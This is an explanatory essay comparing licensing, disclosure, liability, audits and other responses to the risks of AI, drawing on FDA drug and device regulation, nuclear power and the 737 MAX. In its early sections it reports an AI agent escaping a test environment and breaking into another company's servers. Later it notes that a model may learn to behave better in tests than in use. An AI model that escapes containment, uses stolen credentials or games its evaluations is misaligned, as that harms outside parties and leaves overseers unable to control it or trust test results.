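# Regulation, transparency and public oversight compared as responses to the risks of AI and other transformative technologies

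## The risks and the main kinds of response

Governments regulate most dangerous products, from medicines to aircraft, and have begun to regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the tools available to them are older than AI. A government can require approval before a product goes on sale, or make the producer publish what it knows, report accidents, admit outside inspectors or pay for damage. Citizens can deliberate about which risks they will accept, legislatures can set up regulators and hold them to account, and states can make binding agreements with one another. These tools depend on different information and take effect at different times. Which of them suits AI, or any other technology with effects as large, depends on what can go wrong and why developers might not prevent it voluntarily.

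### What makes a technology transformative

A transformative technology is one that could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and its harms may be large and hard to reverse. The comparison comes from Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who in 2016 defined transformative AI by reference to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) calls this comparison too vague to use and identifies practically irreversible change as the common feature of past transformations. No group could undo such a change, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. Getting rid of electricity today would very likely kill people on a catastrophic scale, because healthcare and trade depend on it. Nuclear weapons are irreversible because people know how to build them and great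 powers have to plan accordingly.

Past transformations differ in breadth (how many parts of life they touch) and in extremity (how large the change is). Nuclear weapons transformed warfare and diplomacy but not much else, so Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call AI with a comparable effect "narrowly transformative". Electricity changed almost every part of life. Only the agricultural and industrial revolutions were extreme enough to change the long-run trends in measures of wealth and well-being, and both seem to have been caused by clusters of inventions rather than by any single one. AI may be unusual because it is a general method that yields a cluster of technologies by itself.

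For a regulator, whether a technology's harm can be reversed arguably matters more than how much of the economy the technology affects. Even a narrow technology can do permanent damage, which revising the rules afterward would not undo. Nuclear technology and biotechnology are therefore useful comparisons for AI, even though neither has transformed the whole economy.

### Three classes of AI risk

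The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the risks of general-purpose AI (models that can perform many kinds of task) into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed to this scientific review, which had advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies.

Malicious use is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. In November 2025, one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of a computer intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions.

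A malfunction is a failure to operate as the developer or user intended. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had an AI agent (a system that acts with little human supervision) in a testing environment that was supposed to be isolated. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agent escaped and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had found no report of an AI system carrying out a complete cyberattack by itself in the real world.

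Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across society, and they can arise even if every system works as intended and nobody means any harm. Effects on jobs are one example. The early evidence that Bengio and colleagues reviewed showed no effect on total employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean the danger of large-scale harm from highly capable general-purpose models. A model that helped a novice make a pathogen could pose a systemic risk under the Act, but Bengio and colleagues would classify it as malicious use.

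Mirror life is an example from biotechnology of a danger that does not exist yet. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, with the same chemical formula but mirror-image structures. A mirror organism would be built from the mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that the synthetic biologist John Glass and other experts believe such an organism could threaten life as we know it. Scientists might be able to make one in the next 10 to 30 years, according to Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*. But individual mirror molecules could help researchers find better medicines, so a ban on the organism would need to specify which research in the field is still allowed.

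*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) warned that AI could speed up biotechnology and so make it easier for people with little expertise to engineer dangerous pathogens. By 2025, an OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, according to one study that Bengio and colleagues cite. It remains uncertain how much closer this brings a novice to making a weapon, since the novice still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures.

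### Why developers may take too little care

Developers have reasons to avoid disasters, such as lawsuits and lost customers, and they do spend money on safety, but they may spend too little. Suppose a precaution costs the developer *c* and reduces the expected harm to everyone by *H*. Society gains whenever *c* is less than *H*. But if the developer would bear only a share *s* of the harm, it gains only when *c* is less than *sH*. A developer that considers only its own finances will therefore skip precautions that cost more than *sH* but less than *H*, even though society would gain from them.

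Suppose a month of extra testing costs a developer $50 million and prevents $200 million of expected harm. Society gains $150 million overall, but if the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, it saves itself $20 million and so loses $30 million by testing.

The share *s* is small when the harm falls on outsiders, such as Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's test. Bengio and colleagues give the example of fake intimate images, which cause psychological and social harm to the victims but not to the developer of the image generator. The share is even smaller when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source.

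Outsiders struggle to estimate *H* because the developer knows more than they do about what data it used, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. There are legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property or keeping the model secure. Independent scientists cannot simply repeat the work, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and companies keep their strongest systems in-house.

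California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in partly concerns this gap. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI told the state attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that the company then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident and would keep sharing information with the attorney general.

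Competition raises *c*, because a firm that holds a model back for another month of tests not only pays for the tests but may also lose customers to a rival that did not wait. If every firm reasons this way, there is a race to the bottom, in which each cuts precautions to keep up with the others. Bengio and colleagues see a similar pressure between countries, which may hesitate to slow their own developers if they think other countries will not do the same. In principle, a rule that binds all the rivals removes much of this extra cost, but only where the rule applies, and firms can move elsewhere.

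This argument depends on the developer being able to work out *H*, and often the developer can't. New capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably in training, and tests before release do not reliably predict behaviour afterwards, so even a company that had to pay for all the harm could misjudge it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

A government that wants to correct for too little care has to decide when to act. David Collingridge, a technology policy scholar at the University of Aston in England, described the difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him on the early stage of a technology: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Later the effects are plain, but by then firms, customers and infrastructure depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

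The pacing problem, in which legal institutions change more slowly than technology, makes matters worse. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) gives the example of generative AI, many of whose risks became apparent only once the systems were in wide use. Legal institutions lag partly because officials know less than developers, and partly because technology interest groups lobby to preserve loopholes and trade protections that suit them, as the 2022 *Survey* notes. Major laws also take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, while the best AI systems improve from month to month.

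Bengio and colleagues describe a problem similar to Collingridge's, which they call the evidence dilemma. A government that acts on limited evidence may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected in the meantime.

AI already shows signs of the later stage, when changing a technology is expensive. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by early 2026, and a small number of models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so repairing a model after release disrupts the applications built on it. Open-weight models are even harder to repair because their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, and no one can recall the copies.

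Mirror life is an awkward case for Collingridge's dilemma. Restraint should still be easy because the organism does not exist, and scientists have seen the need for restraint perhaps decades in advance. Yet Ireland finds that preventing the organism's creation is proving harder than one might expect, so foresight may not be enough. Foresight may also be missing altogether. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone warn that a radical innovation could transform society without any smaller upheavals first to serve as warning signs.

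Collingridge thought the dilemma could be managed. He advised proceeding in small steps and keeping designs flexible, so that mistakes are found early and are easy to correct. He also advised adapting the rules as evidence arrives. This approach seems sensible for technologies that allow correction, but it is harder to apply where a single release may be permanent.

### The responses side by side

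A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Because "most capable" is hard to write into a statute, some rules use a compute threshold, which is an amount of calculation used in training, such as 10^25 or 10^26 operations, above which a legal duty applies. The threshold is convenient because a developer can count operations and roughly plan them before training starts. But developers can now also improve a model's results by letting it calculate for longer when it answers a question, and a threshold on training compute doesn't count that extra calculation.

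In a safety framework, a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework typically consists of if-then commitments. For instance, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Most began as voluntary promises, though laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 now require some of these practices.

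The table sets out the main responses in their typical form. Actual laws often combine several of them.

| Response | Who decides | What information they need | Before or after harm | What happens to a violator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing: approval before further development or release | A regulator, product by product | Tests that predict harm | Before | No lawful release; penalties for going ahead anyway |
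| Disclosure duty: publication without approval | The legislature decides what developers must publish; developers still decide what to release | What the developer already knows | Mostly before | Penalties for silence or false statements, but not for the risk itself |
| Incident report: notice of a harm or near miss to an authority | The authority decides how to respond | Prompt facts about the event | After one event, before the next | Penalties for a late or missing report |
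| Independent audit: examination by a body the developer does not control | The auditor judges; the developer or a regulator acts on the findings | Access to models, records and staff | Usually before, or at regular intervals | An adverse finding; a penalty only if the law attaches one |
| Liability: a duty to pay for harm | A court | Proof of the harm and its cause, and often of fault | After, though the prospect of paying can deter beforehand | Damages, sometimes with an order to change conduct |
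| Public deliberation, for example a citizens' assembly | Participants recommend; officials or legislators decide | Balanced evidence that lay people can use | Usually before | Usually nothing, since the advice does not bind |
| Accountable regulator: an agency answerable to legislature, courts and public | The agency, within its legal powers | Expert staff and the power to demand records | Both | Orders and fines for firms; review or dismissal for officials who fail |
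| International agreement | States | Verification: the means of checking that the other parties comply | Mostly before | Pressure, sanctions or withdrawal by other states |

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. It is worth considering alongside the legal tools because somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and testing a model cannot settle that.

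The responses act on different parts of the arithmetic above. Liability raises *s*, the developer's own share of the harm. Disclosure, incident reports and audits help outsiders estimate *H*. Common rules and international agreements reduce what a careful firm loses to its rivals. Licensing instead takes the final decision away from the developer.

These responses also depend on one another. A court can hardly assign blame for an accident if the records stay inside the company, and a regulator that has never seen an incident report has little basis for deciding what to test for. The line between acting before a harm and acting after it is also less clear than it looks in the table. California sued OpenAI after a harm, but it is asking the court to order changes in how the company operates from now on, as well as to make it give up profits from the practices at issue.

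Systemic risks do not fit the table well. For example, if a thousand employers each lawfully hire fewer junior writers, there is no violator to punish and no incident to report.

### Yardsticks for comparison

Tools this different need common yardsticks, and five will serve.

The first test of a response is whether fewer people come to harm than would have otherwise. This is also the hardest criterion to measure. The number of licences refused or reports published shows activity but not its effect on harm, and for rare catastrophes the record may be too short to show whether a response has worked.

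Rules take fees and staff time, and the delays they cause leave people without benefits while they wait. For example, a medicine that arrives late harms people who needed it sooner, although nobody can identify who they are.

Comparing the information each response needs means asking what the decision-maker must know and who knows it. A response that requires a reliable forecast of harm is unlikely to work if no such forecast exists. Even when the developer already has all the necessary information, a response may fail if the developer can withhold it.

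A system can be open to capture or abuse through the people who run it. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions come to favor the firms it regulates, for instance through rules that only large incumbents can afford to follow. Government officials can also abuse a power over dangerous technology by using it to reward friends or silence critics.

Finally, these technologies reach across borders. Developers in one country serve users in many others, firms can relocate to escape strict rules, and customs checks would not stop a downloaded model or a pathogen.

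## Licensing: how approval before release works and its record outside AI

The most studied example of licensing is the approval of new medicines by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and several proposals for licensing AI borrow from it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call the arrangement "approval regulation". They define it as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test a product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed.

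### Tests, dossier, veto, monitoring

A drug company with a promising molecule tests it on animals first and then on people. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity in people without the disease, while Phase II and III trials measure safety and effectiveness in patients. The FDA follows these trials roughly as they happen. The company then submits a dossier of trial results and manufacturing data, which the FDA uses to decide whether the drug may go on sale. Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938 and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic in 1968 (Seidman 1977, *The Politics of Policy Analysis*).

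After approval, the FDA can still order more trials, inspect factories, collect reports of side effects, change the label or take the drug off the market.

Approval regulation needs the power both to require tests and to refuse a product's release. Many rules require tests but give the regulator no veto, or require a permit but no tests. The FDA, for example, mostly inspects food rather than approving each new food product, as Carpenter (2024) points out in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The regulator must also be able to say what the product is, know roughly which harms to look for, and confirm that the tests took place. Drugs meet these conditions fairly well. A molecule stays the same from one patient to the next, researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, and a company would struggle to sell an unapproved medicine in secret because doctors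 prescribe medicines and insurers pay for them. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI models meet the conditions yet.

### When a regulator should approve

Suppose a product brings a benefit *B* if it is safe and a net loss *H* if it is harmful, and let *p* be the probability that it is harmful. (*H* here is the size of the loss, not yet multiplied by its probability.) Approval gains (1 − *p*)*B* on average and loses *pH*. Refusal gains and loses nothing. The regulator should therefore approve when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pH*, which rearranges to

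*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

With *B* = 10 and *H* = 200, the cut-off is 10/210, or 4.8%. If one product in ten of this kind is harmful, the regulator should refuse a product it knows nothing else about.

A test can change the regulator's decision. Take 100 such products, 90 safe and 10 harmful, and a test that catches 80% of the harmful ones and clears 90% of the safe ones. 81 safe products and 2 harmful ones pass. A product that passes has a 2 in 83 chance of being harmful, or 2.4%, so the regulator approves it. If the test catches only 40% of harmful products, 6 of them pass along with the same 81 safe ones. A product that passes then has a 6.9% chance of being harmful, so the regulator refuses it.

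In this example, the test has to catch about 60% of harmful products before a pass can justify approval. Below that, licensing amounts to a ban. But the better test also fails 9 safe products in every 100, and the public never benefits from those.

### Why a veto produces evidence

Carpenter and Ezell observe that a regulator probably sets a higher bar for release than the firm would, and that the firm therefore does more testing than it otherwise would. This effect can be strong. Suppose, with the same numbers, that the firm collects the whole benefit of 10 but would pay for only a tenth of the harm, so that it would lose 20 from a harmful product. Its private cut-off is then 10/30, or 33%, so it would release an untested product with a 10% chance of being harmful and earn 7 on average.

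If the firm ran the better test and held back whatever failed, it would earn 7.7 on average, before paying for the test. The test is worth only 0.7 to the firm without a veto, but the full 7.7 with one, because the firm then earns nothing unless it tests. A disclosure duty alone does not have this effect, because a firm can still release without testing.

The veto also affects how firms behave between applications. Drug companies make more of their profit from new products than from old ones, partly because patents expire, so even a rich company wants a good reputation with the regulator when it next applies.

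This influence seems to weaken once a drug is on sale. Moore and Furberg, whom Carpenter and Ezell cite, found that five years after the FDA approved a set of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. The companies already had approval, and the FDA's main remaining threat, withdrawal, would also hurt patients who rely on the drug. A regulator that plans to approve products early and learn more from later studies should expect some trouble getting those studies done.

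### The 1962 drug law and its critics

Before 1962, US law required evidence that a drug was safe but not that it worked, and a drug could go on sale if the FDA did not object by a deadline. Companies could also hand out experimental drugs with almost no supervision. The FDA did not approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, because one of its medical officers, Frances Kelsey, thought the testing inadequate. But Seidman reports that more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets had gone out to 1,200 American doctors, and women who took them gave birth to ten babies with deformities. Congress responded with the 1962 amendments, which required proof of effectiveness, removed the deadline and put human trials under FDA control.

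In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Peltzman (1973) tried to estimate how the amendments had affected the introduction of new drugs. Peltzman first built a statistical model of how many new chemical entities (drugs with a formula not sold before) companies introduced each year from 1948 to 1962. Its predictors were the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already available. For the years after 1962, the model predicted about 41 new entities a year, but only about 16 appeared. Peltzman attributed the whole gap to the amendments.

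Fewer drugs might be a good thing if the missing ones were useless, so Peltzman compared demand for new drugs soon after launch with demand four years later. He reasoned that if exaggerated claims had misled doctors, demand would fall as they learned how well the drugs worked. It hardly fell, so there had been little waste for the law to prevent. By Seidman's summary, consumers saved roughly $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but lost $300–400 million from the reduced flow of drugs and information, and about $50 million more from weaker competition. Peltzman put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

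The FDA replied that the number of important new drugs had held steady. Peltzman answered that "important" was subjective, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a significant change. At a Senate hearing, Senator Gaylord Nelson attacked the use of sales to measure a drug's worth, since doctors often prescribe badly. That is a reasonable objection to the estimate of waste, but it doesn't explain why the number of new drugs fell.

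Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas made a more damaging criticism of the innovation estimate in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Peltzman's model includes only the demand for drugs, and treats everything it fails to predict after 1962 as the effect of the law. But other things changed at about the same time. Researchers may have used up the easier discoveries of the 1950s, and advances in toxicology made safety testing more expensive whether or not the law required it. Thalidomide also frightened doctors and companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that the number of adventurous drugs would have dropped even if the FDA had done nothing.

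Comparisons with Britain, which regulated drugs less strictly, partly answer this, since British firms worked with the same science and had also seen thalidomide. Peltzman noted that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new entities as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, reviewed the individual drugs available in Britain but not in the United States, and judged that the United States had lost more than it gained by its caution. Peltzman wanted to repeal the amendments, which would have restored the earlier review for safety alone. Wardell wanted regulators to rely less on the single yes-or-no decision and more on monitoring drugs after approval.

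The 1962 law probably did reduce the number of new drugs, though by less than the full gap of 25 a year that Peltzman found. Its effect on safety is much less certain. Peltzman thought the law had so far neither brought significant safety benefits nor blocked any extraordinary advance, but this conclusion rested on guesses about how often another disaster like thalidomide would occur.

The debate also showed how a regulator's incentives can make it stricter about approving products. The FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said the agency could find no congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised approvals were too frequent to count. According to Seidman, FDA staff said that one official who distrusted drug companies had been able to block heart drugs, and the agency approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972. The FDA then removed some of the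 bottlenecks, and by 1974 Wardell was telling senators that it had improved markedly.

### How strict the test should be

The cut-off in the decision rule depends on *B* and *H*, so a regulator that weighs harms and benefits should not demand the same evidence for every product. Drug trials have nonetheless long used a standard threshold under which an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. (This is not the risk that a drug which passed is ineffective, which also depends on how many ineffective drugs go into trials.)

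Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the threshold that would minimise the expected harm to patients. An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo's 2015 working paper of the same title, sets out the method. They estimated the harm from US data on the burden of each disease, counting patients who receive an ineffective drug after approval, those who miss an effective one after a refusal, and those who get the worse treatment during the trial. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, the best threshold was 23.9–27.8%, roughly ten times the standard one. For prostate cancer it was 1.2–1.5%. By this reckoning, the standard threshold is much too strict for some diseases and somewhat too lax for others.

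The calculation assumes that the approval threshold doesn't affect the supply of candidate drugs. If one in four ineffective drugs could pass, companies might bring forward many more weak candidates, and the best threshold would be lower. A reply to Peltzman, *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, makes the related point that cheap, poor trials outcompete expensive, good ones where no referee sets a standard.

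The FDA has recently become more open to this kind of statistics. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) reports that the agency now offers guidance on Bayesian methods for drug trials, as it has for devices since 2010. These methods combine a trial's results with earlier evidence to estimate the probability that a treatment works, which is the kind of number the decision rule uses. The FDA says its guidance documents reflect its current thinking and have no legal force, and someone still has to choose the cut-off.

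### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for devices

Medical devices offer better evidence than the 1962 law, because the FDA has eased its requirements for some types of device but not others. The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Class III devices, the riskiest, generally need full approval with clinical evidence, which cost an average of $75 million in one survey of mostly young firms. For a Class II device, a firm usually has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which cost about $24 million in the same survey. For a Class I device, a firm generally just registers its factory.

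Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied 12 device types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II and 56 that it moved from Class II to Class I. Rogers compared each, before and after the move, with similar types that stayed in the same class. The types that moved and those that stayed had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes it more likely that the change in class caused the later difference between them.

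| Outcome | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up by at least 140%, and by more than 300% against some comparison groups | Up 62%, but not statistically significant in the preferred comparison |
| Prices of procedures using the devices | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious injuries and deaths | No consistent change, but a possible rise in hospitalizations | Hospitalizations down 61–71%; weaker evidence of a fall in deaths |

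Innovation rose most after the move out of Class III, and small firms and firms with little experience with the FDA responded most strongly. So full approval held back a good deal of invention, at least in these established types of device.

The safety results are more surprising. Injuries fell after the FDA stopped reviewing Class II devices before sale. Rogers' explanation is that FDA clearance had given manufacturers some protection in court, and that losing it exposed them to larger damages, so they took more care. Large firms, which could not escape a judgment through bankruptcy, improved the most. If that is right, premarket review had been taking the place of a better safeguard for these devices, the threat of lawsuits. Rogers also estimates that moving a device type out of Class III tends to make it less safe if it has been around for less than about 30 years, and safer after that,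 when engineers know how it tends to fail.

In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which responds to an earlier draft, Fiedler found a problem in the injury data. The FDA's database began to include reports from hospitals in 1991, from distributors and volunteers in 1993, and from manufacturers in 1996, and many of the moves from Class II to Class I happened around the same time. Differences in recorded injuries before and after those moves may therefore reflect changes in reporting. In the later version, Rogers argues against this, partly because a 2015 change affecting devices that had no legal protection to lose produced no improvement in safety. That result fits the liability explanation, but it also fits Fiedler's concern, since the expansion of reporting had ended long before 2015.

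Neither Rogers nor Fiedler would generalize the Class III results to every high-risk device. The FDA picked these 12 types because it already thought lighter rules would be enough. The findings support relaxing approval for familiar products, but they provide much less evidence about new products whose failures nobody has seen.

### Reactors and aircraft

Critics of licensing often point to nuclear power, where costs in the United States rose steeply from the late 1960s. In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. American reactors that were unfinished at the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania were especially expensive, as regulators added requirements and builders had to redo work. But in South Korea, which also licenses reactors, costs fell as the country repeatedly built similar designs.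 This suggests that changing requirements during construction may raise costs more than requiring approval does.

Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler objected that the figures leave out interest during construction, which matters for judging regulation because a slow regulator adds to costs largely through delay. They also pointed out that nobody had independently audited the Korean numbers. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) broke down the costs of American plants and traced most of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. Safety rules account for some of the increase in American costs, and poor productivity on building sites accounts for some of the rest. None of these cost studies estimates how many accidents the rules prevented.

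The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the design of the Boeing 737 MAX, but two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's own employees to check much of the work on the agency's behalf, and the FAA had handed most of the certification of the MAX to Boeing.

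A US House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS and that its employees who acted for the FAA had conflicts of interest. In 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Boeing had also sought approval for the MAX as a variant of the original 737, which dated from 1967, so the review concentrated on what had changed.

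In terms of the decision rule, the FAA's test was worse than it thought. Delegation can be reasonable, and Boeing's engineers did understand the aircraft better than anyone at the agency. Airline accidents had also become much rarer over decades in which the FAA delegated. But a regulator can use its veto well only if the relevant information reaches it. Monitoring after approval was also slow, and the FAA grounded the MAX only after its second crash.

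### How slowly society should adopt a transformative technology

Approval settles whether one product may go on sale. A technology that could spread through the whole economy also raises the question of how fast it should be adopted. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents an economic model of this question. Every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage continues there.

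In the model, a sector should switch once

gain from switching now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss from being stuck.

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, *λ* is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot go back. The loss is the present value of all future damage and lost output. Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*, so more sectors can safely switch. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up later.

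Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% starting probability (*μ*) that the new technology will cause a disaster. They assume that such a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, that a sector using the technology would have an even chance of being unable to switch back to the old one, and that the damage would be worth one to five times the sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* falls to about 8%, and after 40 it falls to about 3%. If the old technology improves at 2% a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years when the new one improves at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 when it improves at 3.8%.

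In the paper's model, a better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. The damage grows along with the technology's abilities, and when output is growing fast, a short delay loses little compared with the long future that a disaster would spoil. The size of the effect depends heavily on the discount rate, which the paper sets at 4%. Damage that grows at 3.8% a year shrinks by only 0.2% a year in present value, so a permanent loss has a present value of about 500 times its first-year size. At 2.6% growth, the multiple is about 71. The 60-year figure therefore depends heavily on a growth rate just below the discount rate, and it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast for AI.

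The paradox also depends on the damage being large. If the damage from a disaster in a sector would be smaller than the new technology's output there, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner, although some caution is still worthwhile. If rules could prevent the harmful uses themselves, Acemoglu and Lensman accept that faster adoption could be best.

The model's most important assumption for licensing is that society learns whether the technology is dangerous simply by waiting, however few sectors use it. If people discover the dangers mainly through use, they learn little from a long wait, and it would be better to let a few sectors adopt the technology first. Acemoglu and Lensman name this as a question for later work.

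Unregulated firms in the model switch to the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also switch in the wrong order. Social media companies, for instance, could profit from AI-generated disinformation that does great harm to democracy. A uniform tax on the technology would slow everyone down without correcting the order. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a regulator who knows roughly which sectors are most dangerous can improve on an unregulated market by keeping the technology out of them until a set date. This would be closer to licensing particular uses than to making a single decision about the technology.

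Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, present a model closer to the FDA's method, in which the regulator learns from experiments. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release an algorithm at once or must test it in a restricted setting, and then uses the results to allow release or require withdrawal. In their model, a tax cannot achieve the same result because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each believes.

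## Licensing AI models: proposals and the US release decisions of 2026

At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, two witnesses recommended licensing advanced AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wanted a new agency to license work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and frequent critic of AI companies, wanted a body like the FDA to weigh a model's risks against its benefits before a company deployed it widely. Congress passed no such law, but in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw its two most powerful models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of its newest one.

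### What the early proposals would have licensed

The proposals of 2023 and 2024 differed on which activities should require a licence. Carpenter and Ezell list plans to license the development of models, their deployment and the operation of large data centres. Microsoft proposed licences for developers of the most capable models and for the data centres that run them. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent body to license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models. Those companies would have had to test their models before release and report harmful incidents.

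Whether a licence is required for training or for release affects which harms it could prevent. A release licence would leave a company free to train a dangerous model and use it in-house. It would not have covered the internal test in which OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. A training licence would apply earlier, but the regulator would have to decide before anyone knew what the model could do.

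The proposals were less clear about what evidence would justify a refusal, and Carpenter and Ezell complain that the debate relied mostly on vague metaphors about the FDA. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report some test results to the government but gave officials no veto. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### How well AI fits the conditions for approval

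An AI model is harder to define as a single product than a drug is. Customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) or build it into software that lets it use tools, and either step can change its risks. A regulator would have to decide which changes need a new approval, and whether an incident with one version is evidence about the others. Even an unreleased model could do harm, because a thief could copy it and run it, whereas failed drugs tend to be harmless once they are shelved. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether large training runs and data centres should need approval too.

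Carpenter and Ezell see measuring risk as perhaps the most important obstacle. Drug regulators have large enough samples to estimate how often a known side effect happens, but nobody has comparable figures for catastrophic harm from AI. The usual substitute is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to regulators' stress tests of financial firms. Before the 2008 crisis, those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, and red-teamers likewise tend to look for failures they have already imagined. A model might also learn in training to behave better in tests than in use.

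These problems are less serious for some narrow capabilities. For example, testers can count how often a model breaks into a practice network, so a licence tied to hacking ability seems more workable than one that requires a developer to show its model is safe in general.

The regulator also has to know that the tests took place and were done properly. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and regulators see hundreds of indicators for each large bank every quarter. AI developers face no comparable supervision. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's office for testing AI models, has an operating budget of $15 million, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the center needs $84 million a year to do the work the administration has planned for it.

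Finally, licensing fails if developers can easily work without a licence. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues that they can, because training a mid-sized model on rented computers is hard to tell apart from weather forecasting from the outside. Carpenter and Ezell are more hopeful about the largest models, whose training takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it might notice. Both could be right, because training the largest models is hard to hide for now but gets easier to hide as better methods reduce the computing power needed for the same result.

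Koonin accepts that domestic oversight can make domestic firms more accountable, but says it cannot limit what the rest of the world builds. Strict rules might even drive developers abroad. In medicines, though, European regulators started with laxer standards than the FDA's and then tightened them, rather than joining the feared race to the bottom.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of licensing AI. American drug law began in 1906 with inspections and the power to remove products, and the power to veto new drugs came decades later, after pharmacology and statistics had improved. AI regulators could similarly learn from lighter rules, such as registration and reporting, before trying to approve models. But Carpenter and Ezell admit that this gradual approach could fail if the worst harms arrive early and are hard to undo.

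### From Mythos to the June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and restricted access to it. Trump had promised to remove burdens on AI companies, but his administration now began to consider reviewing models before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing advanced models only once they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then partly retracted this, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* by Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two long-standing critics of AI licensing.

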